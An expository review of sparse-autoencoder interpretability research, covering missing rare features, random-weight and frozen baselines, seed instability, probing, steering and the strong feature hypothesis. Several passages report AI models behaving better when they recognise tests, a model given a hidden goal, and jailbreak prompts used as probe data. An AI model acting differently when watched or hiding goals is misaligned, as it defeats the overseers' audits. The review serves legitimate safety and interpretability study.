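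A larger dictionary could in principle recover these concepts, but training it may take too much compute. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah observed that the dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections. He guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which implies at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contained. He called these rare features a kind of "dark matter", whose influence researchers can observe without being able to isolate the features themselves. Researchers might be unable to extract some of them unless methods become far more efficient.

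A single rare feature has little effect on average scores. If a concept matters on one token in ten million, and losing it adds 2 to the loss on that token, the average loss rises by only 0.0000002. Losing a million such concepts would add 0.2, which is close to the whole gap in the invented example above. An autoencoder could therefore lack a very large number of rare features and still recover most of the loss.

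A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, one latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A search for a single strongly active latent would miss such a concept.

### Training on a narrower range of text

If frequency decides which concepts get a latent, researchers can also help a rare concept get one by training the dictionary on narrower text, where the concept is more frequent. If medical text made up 1% of a general corpus, a term that occurred once in ten million tokens of the corpus, and only in the medical text, would occur once in 100,000 tokens of that text. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, it would then need a dictionary one-hundredth the size.

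O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. The autoencoders explained roughly 15–20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope autoencoders and consistently recovered more of the loss. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations. Examples from a Gemma Scope autoencoder on the same subject included latents for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

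Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept had to be common in the language model's training text or in the autoencoder's to get a feature, because the two texts were very similar. O'Neill and colleagues' result shows that the autoencoder's training text matters, because they changed it while using the same language models as Gemma Scope.

When measured with the method of Engels and colleagues, the medical autoencoders left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and less of it was linearly predictable, as would be expected if they had learned features that general-purpose dictionaries lack. The nonlinear part of the error was higher, though. Because this part is defined relative to the layer's total variance, the higher value means that it grew even as the total error shrank.

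The results of O'Neill and colleagues support the claim that training an autoencoder on one subject recovers many missing linear features within that subject. They don't establish the paper's stronger conclusion, that a reasonably sized autoencoder can learn all the features a domain requires. The nonlinear error remains, and gains on medical questions don't show how much such an autoencoder would capture of the model's representation of other subjects.

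### Features that need more than one direction

Some features may need more than one direction. The ring of weekdays mentioned earlier is one proposed example, and Engels and colleagues cite evidence of circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. Locating a point on a circle takes two coordinates, so no single latent can represent the whole cycle.

A dictionary can still reconstruct such a circle. One way is to give each part of it a separate latent. If *n* latents point in equally spaced directions and only the nearest one is active, the average share of squared length that the reconstruction misses is

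$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

The reconstruction error is 6.4% with seven latents, one per weekday, and 0.4% with 28. A larger dictionary improves the reconstruction by dividing the circle of weekdays into smaller pieces. Each piece might have a clear name and a high interpretability score, but the order of the days would appear only in the angles between latents.

Alternatively, four latents pointing north, south, east and west can reconstruct every point perfectly if two can be active at once. A point 30 degrees north of east needs an activation of 0.87 on the east latent and 0.50 on the north one. Neither activation identifies the day by itself, because the position depends on their ratio. Variance explained and loss recovered could therefore both be perfect even when explaining the latents one at a time would miss a multidimensional feature.

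Olah thinks circular features are compatible with the linear picture, because they can still add to other features and lengthen as they get stronger, which is all his preferred definition of linearity requires. Each point on the circle then has its own direction, so the circle amounts to a continuous collection of one-dimensional features. If the network represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, he suggests, that would be evidence of a continuous feature rather than seven separate features arranged in a ring.

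Curves may also be more complicated than circles. Neighbouring points on a smooth curve lie in almost the same direction, so a network that needs to distinguish them can bend the curve into additional dimensions. Olah warns that if the main dimensions show a clean shape, researchers may dismiss the others as noise even though they are essential for telling the points apart. More latents could recover these bends, but only as further small pieces.

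Representations that aren't linear even in Olah's sense are a harder case. Engels and colleagues cite a study of small recurrent networks, trained on artificial data, that found layered, "onion-like" features that don't lie in any linear subspace. If large language models contain anything similar, a dictionary could at best cover it with many separate latents, without revealing the rule that connects them. Such structure could explain the constant nonlinear error, but very rare features or imperfect encoders could explain it equally well.

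## Whether the scores would look the same without real features

An autoencoder's latents could be easy to name and could reconstruct most of a layer's activations even if they had little to do with how the network works. Researchers have checked for this by repeating the measurements on language models with random weights, on autoencoders with partly random weights, and on autoencoders retrained from a different random start. Automated interpretability scores do badly in these checks because they can be about as high for a large model with random weights as for a trained one.

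### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with noise with the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and back, and randomised the rest. A third used Pythia's weights from before training. As a case where descriptions should fail, they also fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared.

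They used a test with highlighted tokens to give 100 latents from each autoencoder automated interpretability scores. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while scores for the random inputs were near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in small models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

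Explained variance was also often similar for trained and randomised models. The loss recovered metric isn't meaningful for randomised models, because they predict text very badly with or without the reconstruction.

A measure that did tell the models apart was how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is token *t*'s share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples, the spread is the entropy

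$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on ten tokens has an entropy of about 2.3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models and was generally lower in the randomised ones. Latents in the randomised models tended to fire on single words such as "papers" or "trainers". Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

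A description can make a latent that responds to a single word sound more abstract than it is. One latent in a randomised model was described in terms of adjectives of size, but the active token in each of its three strongest examples was "small".

Random networks can produce such latents because they pass on structure from the text. Suppose each input vector is **x** = **Dz**, where **z** is a list of properties, mostly zero, and each column of **D** is the direction for one property. Multiplying by a random matrix **W** gives

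$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{z}$$

The same few properties are present along new directions, so an autoencoder may still find them. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random layers with a ReLU even seemed to make some inputs easier to reconstruct sparsely.

A latent for "papers" therefore correctly describes something in a random network's activations. The high scores are evidence that the activations have sparse structure that people can name, but not that training created it. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models, and they cite work on chess models in which autoencoders extracted considerably more structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its concepts already appear sparsely in the input, which needn't be true of a useful chess concept such as a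 fork.

### Known features that the autoencoder misses

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these was BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active latents across a batch. It had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

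In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

Part of the gap between the 71% of variance explained and the 7–9% of features recovered arises because some features fire much more often than others. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An autoencoder can therefore miss most features and still capture most of the activity. But explained variance was the same whether the recovered features accounted for about half of the firings or nearly all of them, so it is a poor guide even to how much activity comes from correctly identified features.

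The artificial features fire independently of each other, unlike those in a real network. The experiment shows that high explained variance doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has recovered the features, but it can't show what share of a language model's features one finds.

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. With a frozen decoder, the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction stays random, but training still determines when the latent fires. With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can turn up to about 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). With a frozen encoder, each latent fires according to a random weighted sum of the model's activations, and training sets only its threshold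 and direction.

They compared these versions with fully trained autoencoders on four tests. In the interpretability test, a model uses a latent's description to sort 100 passages, half of which activate the latent. Sparse probing uses only the best latent for each property of the text. The causal test swaps some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for another city, such as Tokyo. If the edit succeeds, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

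| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | not stated | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Sparse probing (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | not stated | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions match fully trained autoencoders, so passing the usual tests doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The table supports this for the soft-frozen decoder, but the fully frozen versions do clearly worse on reconstruction and causal editing. The editing score averages success at changing the target attribute with success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. Above 0.5, the frozen versions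 gain about a third to a half as much as the fully trained autoencoder.

The soft-frozen version isn't a fully random baseline. Gemma-2-2B's activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions. If the starting directions are uniformly random, the best of the 73,728 has a cosine similarity with any given feature of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 73{,}728}{2{,}304}} \approx 0.1$$

Turning that direction 37 degrees towards the feature raises the similarity to about 0.68. The soft-frozen latents can therefore learn a good deal about real features while staying close to their starting points. Their high scores may mean that a latent can be useful even if it points only roughly in a feature's direction.

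Freezing the decoder is also a weak control for the interpretability and probing tests, because both depend only on when the latents fire, which the encoder determines. It is a better control for reconstruction. By a rough calculation, 160 directions chosen from 73,728 random ones can reproduce 40% to 70% of the squared length of a vector with no structure, depending on how well they are chosen. The frozen decoder's 58%, with about 160 active latents, is within that range and therefore unremarkable.

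The strictest control for interpretability is to freeze the encoder so that it is never trained. Korznikov and colleagues tested a random sample of 200 latents from a dictionary made this way, and about 30% scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. If the sample is representative, about 22,000 latents in the dictionary would score above 0.7. A large number of nameable latents is therefore weak evidence of learned features. Fully trained latents still average 0.90, so training does make latents easier to describe.

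Another weakness of sparse probing is that it picks the best latent from tens of thousands, some of which will track a property such as sentiment by chance. The frozen encoder scores within 0.05 of the fully trained one on this test, so a single successful probe is little better evidence than a good description.

### Retraining from a different start

If an autoencoder finds the network's own features, a second one trained on the same activations should find most of them too. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement between seeds with larger dictionaries and the TopK activation function.

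They paired latents from two runs to maximize their average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 for a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a smaller dictionary for Pythia-160M. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of each run's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

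Some unshared latents had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its similarity to the latent it was matched with in the other run was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss concepts that another run would find, and a latent with a good description may not recur.

Other studies found higher rates, partly because they compared only the decoder directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 44% to 68% of latents recurred in ten language models, although the latents with the largest effects often didn't, because they were rebuilding the dominant direction described earlier. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.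 They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if in at most 5%.

These are some of their results for dictionaries with 16,384 latents:

| Design | Active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
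| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The TopK autoencoders that explain more variance have fewer stable latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the share of stable latents fell from about 64% with 64 active latents to 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction score alone can therefore favour latents that another training run wouldn't find.

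Latents could recur at a low rate even if they represent real features. If a network has far more features than the dictionary has latents, each run might learn a different selection of them, and larger dictionaries should then agree more. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less. Gerasimov and colleagues found mixed results. Expanding the dictionary from 16,384 latents to 65,536 cut the unstable share from 21.9% to 8.8% in an early layer of GPT-2, but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M. A shortage of latents may explain some of the disagreement in GPT-2, but it doesn't explain the Pythia results.

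Recurrence across runs separates trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, even though automated interpretability scores could still be high. Recurrence would probably also distinguish the soft-frozen dictionaries from fully trained ones. Even if two of their latents from different runs each turned as far as possible towards the same feature, their similarity would be only about 0.46, below the 0.7 needed for a match.

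### What the recurring latents contribute

The latents that recur also contribute more to explained variance and the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed either a random group of stable latents or a group of unstable ones four times as large, to offset the unstable latents' lower firing rate. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so at those rates the unstable group would fire about 1.6 times as often in total. Removing it still had little effect on explained variance or the model's predictions, while removing the stable group damaged both much more. Some of the difference may come from the stable latents' stronger activations.

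Stable and unstable latents also had different descriptions. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Unstable latents thus tend to respond to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro", while stable ones more often respond to how words are used.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue, however, that unstable latents are often different ways of dividing up the same subspace (all the vectors that a group of directions can combine to make), and not simply noise. In an artificial example, they placed 80 features throughout a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different pairs of directions can combine to make any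 point in a plane, so each run can learn different latents and still recover the plane.

In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also captured the unstable latents of other runs well. This is weak evidence of a shared subspace, because the unstable latents effectively spread over about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and any two subspaces of that size overlap heavily by chance. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run, which worked about as well on another run. This suggests that the same regions of activation space produce unstable latents in each run, but it doesn't prove that every unstable latent is part of a recurring subspace.

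### Latents that split and combine

The units an autoencoder learns depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller autoencoder's performance, so they carried information it had missed. Others were new versions of latents it already had, and behaved similarly enough to replace them.

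Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents. The second autoencoder often broke these latents down into combinations of latents from its own, smaller dictionary. For example, a latent for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

This is a serious problem for counting features. A small dictionary might represent Einstein with three active latents, and a large one with a single latent. Both could reconstruct the same vector using clearly named latents but give different feature counts. The second autoencoder's breakdown doesn't show that the language model stores Einstein as those three parts, because that autoencoder is also trained to find any sparse decomposition that fits.

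Splitting can also lower sensitivity. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work in which a general latent for words starting with "L" may not fire on "lion" because a more specific latent fires instead. The general latent then appears to miss an instance of its concept, though the dictionary as a whole still represents that word.

### Features of the data and features of the model

These results point to a difference between features of the data and features of the model. A feature of the data is a regularity in the inputs that remains visible in the network's activations. A feature of the model is one that the network's later computations use. Many features are both, but training an autoencoder only to reconstruct one layer does not distinguish between the two kinds.

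Suppose a dataset contains news and recipes in English and French. The network stores language and genre along perpendicular directions of length one, and later layers read them separately. An autoencoder could represent a French recipe with a "French" latent and a "recipe" latent, each with an activation of 1, for a total activity penalty of 2. But a single "French recipe" latent, pointing halfway between the two directions, needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries use four latents to cover the four kinds of text, and both reconstruct every vector perfectly.

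Training therefore favours the combined latents, even though the model uses language and genre separately. The combined latents would probably have high interpretability scores and reappear in every training run. Recurrence is good evidence that the activations and the training method determine a latent, but weaker evidence that the model itself uses that latent as a unit.

Interventions provide evidence of how a model uses its representations, which firing patterns alone can't provide. If changing only the language direction makes the model switch from French to English but still write a recipe, the model evidently uses language separately from genre. The Kobe Bryant experiment described earlier gave similar evidence, since changing the question changed which latents affected the answer. A score based only on when those latents fire would not have reflected that change.

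Soft-frozen autoencoders matched fully trained ones on the editing test, so causal tests need baselines too. That test trains a mask to choose which latents to swap, so success could come from a well-chosen group rather than from any single meaningful latent. Testing latents one at a time, without using the desired result to choose them, would give better evidence about single features.

### Which of the five fractions hold up

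The share of latents that match a concept is the least reliable of the five fractions as evidence about a network. Random networks and random encoders both produce many latents with good descriptions, and the number of matches also changes with the dictionary's size and random initialization. The share of *neurons* that match is more reliable, because neurons are part of the network, while latents come from a second training run. Bau and colleagues also ran a control, a random rotation, which removed most of the matched concepts.

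Specificity, sensitivity and the activation-weighted share accurately describe a unit, whatever the scores in a random network. The Arabic latent, for example, does fire mostly on Arabic. But a latent in a random network could be as specific to the word "papers" as this one is to Arabic, so high scores don't show that the network learned the concept or uses it.

Explained variance is still a valid measure of reconstruction, but it needs a baseline before it can be used as evidence about features. In Gemma-2-2B, random directions explained 58% of the variance and fully trained ones explained 85%. Learning the directions therefore removed about 64% of the error that random directions left, which is more informative than the 85% alone.

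The share of effect on the output holds up best. The controls don't affect the results from ablating neurons in ResNet-50, because those experiments involved no learned dictionary. In autoencoders, stable latents matter most to the model's predictions, which suggests that much of the measured effect doesn't depend on an accident of training. The attribution-graph scores are less certain, because they depend on transcoders, which Korznikov and colleagues did not test with frozen parts.

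## What this means for explaining networks by neurons and features

A unit that captures only a small part of a network's representation can still be useful, depending on the purpose. Someone building a detector can ignore the unit's weak firings, but showing that a model contains nothing dangerous requires accounting for the whole model. Tests since 2025 suggest that learned features work best for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. For concepts that someone can already name, simpler tools usually work as well or better.

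### What each use needs

| Use | What it depends on | What the user can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting one known concept | Specificity above a chosen cut-off, and sensitivity if misses are costly | Firings below the cut-off |
| Steering a model | A predictable effect on the output at high activation | The rest of the unit's activation range |
| Finding unexpected concepts | Some units that match a concept, even if their share is low | Units with no clear meaning |
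| Explaining one output | The share of the effect on that output that passes through units people understand | Units that are inactive on that input |
| Showing that a model contains nothing dangerous | Nearly complete coverage of variance and effect, on all inputs | Nothing |

Detection, steering and discovery can all succeed with a few good units, even if most of the dictionary is unintelligible. Explaining a single output is harder, because the units that matter may rank far below the most active ones, as the California latent did in the Kobe Bryant example.

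Ruling out danger is harder still, because the dictionary must include every dangerous concept. If a dictionary has an independent 99% chance of including each of 100 dangerous concepts, it has only a 37% chance of including them all. Real dictionaries miss many rare concepts, so their coverage is probably much worse.

### Detecting a known concept

The main alternative to a latent is a linear probe, which works like the sparse probes described earlier but uses every coordinate of the activation vector. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two on prompts asking for help with something harmful, using activations from a chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

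The researchers expected latents to do better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns. These prompts included new jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safety training) and harmless requests that quote harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capitals.

The linear probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time on these prompts. The best single latent couldn't even fit the training data. A group of about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

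Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, the score fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. So a reconstruction can look nearly perfect on familiar data and still lose information that a detector needs on unfamiliar data. The researchers couldn't tell whether the dictionary also lacked the right latents or whether the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a combination of a few basic concepts.

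Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They simulated a practitioner who tries several methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation data. When they added classifiers built on 16 or 128 latents to five standard methods, the practitioner chose a latent-based classifier for 14 tasks, but the average score on new data fell slightly.

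Using latents did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce, one answer was much more common than the other, or some labels were wrong. Classifiers built on latents often did worse than an ordinary linear classifier when the new data differed in kind from the training data, for example in its language. In a task to recognise the phrase "living room", one of the eight latents used responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the score on the changed data by 0.024, so these classifiers can learn accidental patterns too.

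*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes several early gains that disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough alternative. But latents did better on simpler datasets where one latent closely matched the concept. A latent for Arabic script may therefore be a good detector even though a latent for harmful intent is not.

### Steering towards a known concept

*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for detection and steering. In the steering test, a model has to answer a prompt fluently while working in a given concept, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge when asked where to go today. Asking the model to include the concept and fine-tuning it (training it further on suitable examples) both worked better than raising the activation of the latent that best predicted the concept.

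Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result was unfair to autoencoders. When they used labelled data to select and name the latents, steering worked nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Much of the earlier gap may therefore have come from choosing the wrong latents, which would fit the evidence that the latents most active on a concept often aren't the ones that most influence the output. But someone with enough labelled data to choose the right latent could also use it to train a probe or fine-tune the model.

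### Finding unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the user specified the concept in advance in all these unfavourable comparisons. They recommend autoencoders for questions whose answer is a concept the user has yet to identify. The autoencoder's dictionary then supplies thousands of candidates, and the user keeps the ones that are relevant to the question.

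One of their examples comes from earlier work by Movva and others, who studied what makes people engage with news headlines. The researchers trained an autoencoder on vectors representing the text, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions became hypotheses, for example that headlines about a particular subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods of text analysis, and raters found them more helpful.

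Imperfect latents do little harm here because researchers can check each hypothesis without them. They can label the headlines for the concept a latent describes, then test whether those labels predict engagement. A latent that misses half the relevant headlines can still suggest the right concept. But the check can't reveal concepts missing from the dictionary, so this method can find some concepts that predict engagement without ruling out others.

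Peng and colleagues also cite work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic on how language models produce their answers. In one case, a model wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Before it began the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active, and interventions confirmed that the model was planning ahead. In another case, a model added 36 and 59 by combining a latent for sums ending in 5 with one for adding roughly 40 and 50. Few people would have thought to train probes for these concepts. The latents also had to be specific, because one that fired on all animals couldn't have shown that the model was planning to write "rabbit".

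Individual latents can reveal flaws in a dataset, but simpler methods can sometimes reveal them too. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their own datasets by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

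Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who cares mainly about controlling models may find discovery less important. They also expect autoencoders to get better at handling known concepts, so the distinction reflects the tools' current advantage and may not be permanent.

### What laboratories did

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made autoencoder research a lower priority in 2025, citing its own results and similar ones from other groups. It still expected autoencoders to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, but no longer expected them to transform the field. The company also released the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders that year.

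Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the change. The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, judging progress by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. It now thinks it learned little from this, because nobody knew what a smaller error would let researchers do. It also sees no sign that the remaining error will go away. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda (2025), argued for testing methods on concrete safety problems in today's models instead of pursuing a complete understanding of them. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

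Anthropic used a direction inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 to audit the model before releasing it. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and behaving well during them. When the auditors subtracted a direction that represented awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

Google DeepMind reports that the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and that autoencoder features did no better. The audit is good evidence that changing one direction can reveal something important about a released model, though researchers also have to rule out side effects of the change itself. It is weaker evidence for learned dictionaries such as autoencoders, since the pair of prompts took much less compute and worked at least as well.

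In a practice audit, autoencoder features also helped people discover a hidden goal that other researchers had given a model. But semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, worked well too.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Proving a model safe by checking its features one at a time would require a large dictionary of features, and it would also require the strong feature hypothesis to be true. Under this hypothesis, everything the network computes decomposes into directions that each have one meaning people can understand. Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued against this hypothesis in a 2024 essay. He accepted that networks represent many things as directions but saw little reason to think that they represent everything this way.

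One of his objections is that a variable can have a clear role without a recognisable meaning. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network has similar internal variables, a researcher who looks only at which inputs activate them will probably call them uninterpretable.

A latent can also seem to represent different things depending on which inputs researchers examine. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural when the model processed relative clauses. Their strongest activations across the whole dataset suggested something more specific, so a name based on those activations would have missed their role in processing relative clauses.

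His central argument uses a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a direction might stand for Arabic script. It represents something tacitly if it behaves as though it has the knowledge but no single part stands for it. For example, the chess program AlphaZero might choose a move because a search 200 moves deep found that it led to better positions. The program has an explicit record of its choice, but it may have no part that represents the reasons.

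Smith thinks this matters most for goals and deception. Bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce, but they don't represent reproduction as a goal. A model might similarly pursue a goal that doesn't correspond to any feature, and a search for dangerous features would miss it.

He also argues that explicit representations can't explain everything, because something has to use them. If a system looks up a rule to decide how a knight can move, it still has to apply the rule. A second rule for applying the first would also have to be applied, so at some point the system must act correctly without looking up a rule.

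This is a strong argument against treating a list of features as a complete explanation, but a weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true. Each layer might compute its features from the previous layer's, starting from the input tokens. The list would then include every intermediate result, but researchers would still have to explain how the weights turn one layer's features into the next layer's. The chess example shows only that tacit representation is possible, and Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model.

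Commenters raised several difficulties:

- One doubted that current methods could distinguish a false hypothesis from a network whose features are real directions that people can't interpret. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that didn't fit the feature model would be evidence against it. He gave circular representations as an example, though he conceded that defenders could accommodate them by complicating the hypothesis.
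- Another suggested that feedforward blocks were already a straightforward counterexample. Smith agreed that this was the most natural reading, but noted that *Toy Models of Superposition* had offered a way to explain such blocks as approximately manipulating directions.
- A third argued that networks should use directions where they have to combine several pieces of information and make decisions about them in the same layer. Smith replied that theory gives some reason to expect this, but that only experiments can settle it.

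In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and stated in the title that the hypothesis *is* wrong. He thought the argument about rules needing further rules had probably always been enough to refute versions in which every feature has a single meaning. He found it more defensible to drop the requirement that features be interpretable, though he remained sceptical of that version too. He still regarded autoencoders as useful approximations for exploring a model.

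Companies that build on features are more optimistic. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that researchers have complete access to a model's weights and activations, and that autoencoders and transcoders can break those activations into interpretable parts. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this view. Access alone also doesn't answer Smith's argument, because a tacit representation would be fully visible in the weights without there being a feature to find.

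The better argument for features is that they have led researchers to findings they could then confirm, such as a model's plan to use "rabbit" as a rhyme. If latents had nothing to do with how models work, interventions based on them should have failed much more often. But these successes support only the weaker claim that some features are real and useful, which Smith accepts.

### Content spread across the whole vector

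An alternative is to explain an activation vector as a structure, such as a sentence with a subject and an object. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out that adding up the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" gives the same sum for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", but language models can tell the two sentences apart.

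Their solution gives one vector to each element, or filler, and another to each position, or role. Multiplying every entry of the filler's vector **f** by every entry of the role's vector **r** produces a matrix, **f** ⊗ **r**. The full representation adds up these matrices and converts the total into a vector:

$$\mathbf{E} = W\left(\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i\otimes\mathbf{r}_i\right)+\mathbf{b}$$

Suppose "cats" and "subject" are both (1, 0), and "dogs" and "object" are both (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the matrices for the two sentences are

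$$\text{cats chase dogs: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{dogs chase cats: }\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the two animals' vectors without their roles would give (1, 1) for both.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. Across all 25 layers, they replaced the model's vectors for the problem, but not for the instructions, with the formula's output. The model remained almost as accurate, with the largest gap, 2.36%, in arithmetic.

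They then edited parts of the representation by subtracting the vector for one filler in its role and adding another. In a sentence about economists and polite tourists, they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model responded as if it had read about polite economists. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Each edit changes every number in the vector, so the method doesn't depend on any neuron representing part of the sentence by itself. Changing an element's role also involved editing the vectors of other tokens, and the edits worked much less well when the researchers changed only that element's own token.

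The fit measures behaviour by counting correct answers, so it doesn't show that the model made the same mistakes with the formula as without it. This matters most for syllogisms, where the original model was right only 76% of the time. The result is also limited because the researchers had to specify the roles themselves and chose tasks with a clear structure. A good fit shows that the formula contains the information the model needs, but the model might use a simpler scheme.

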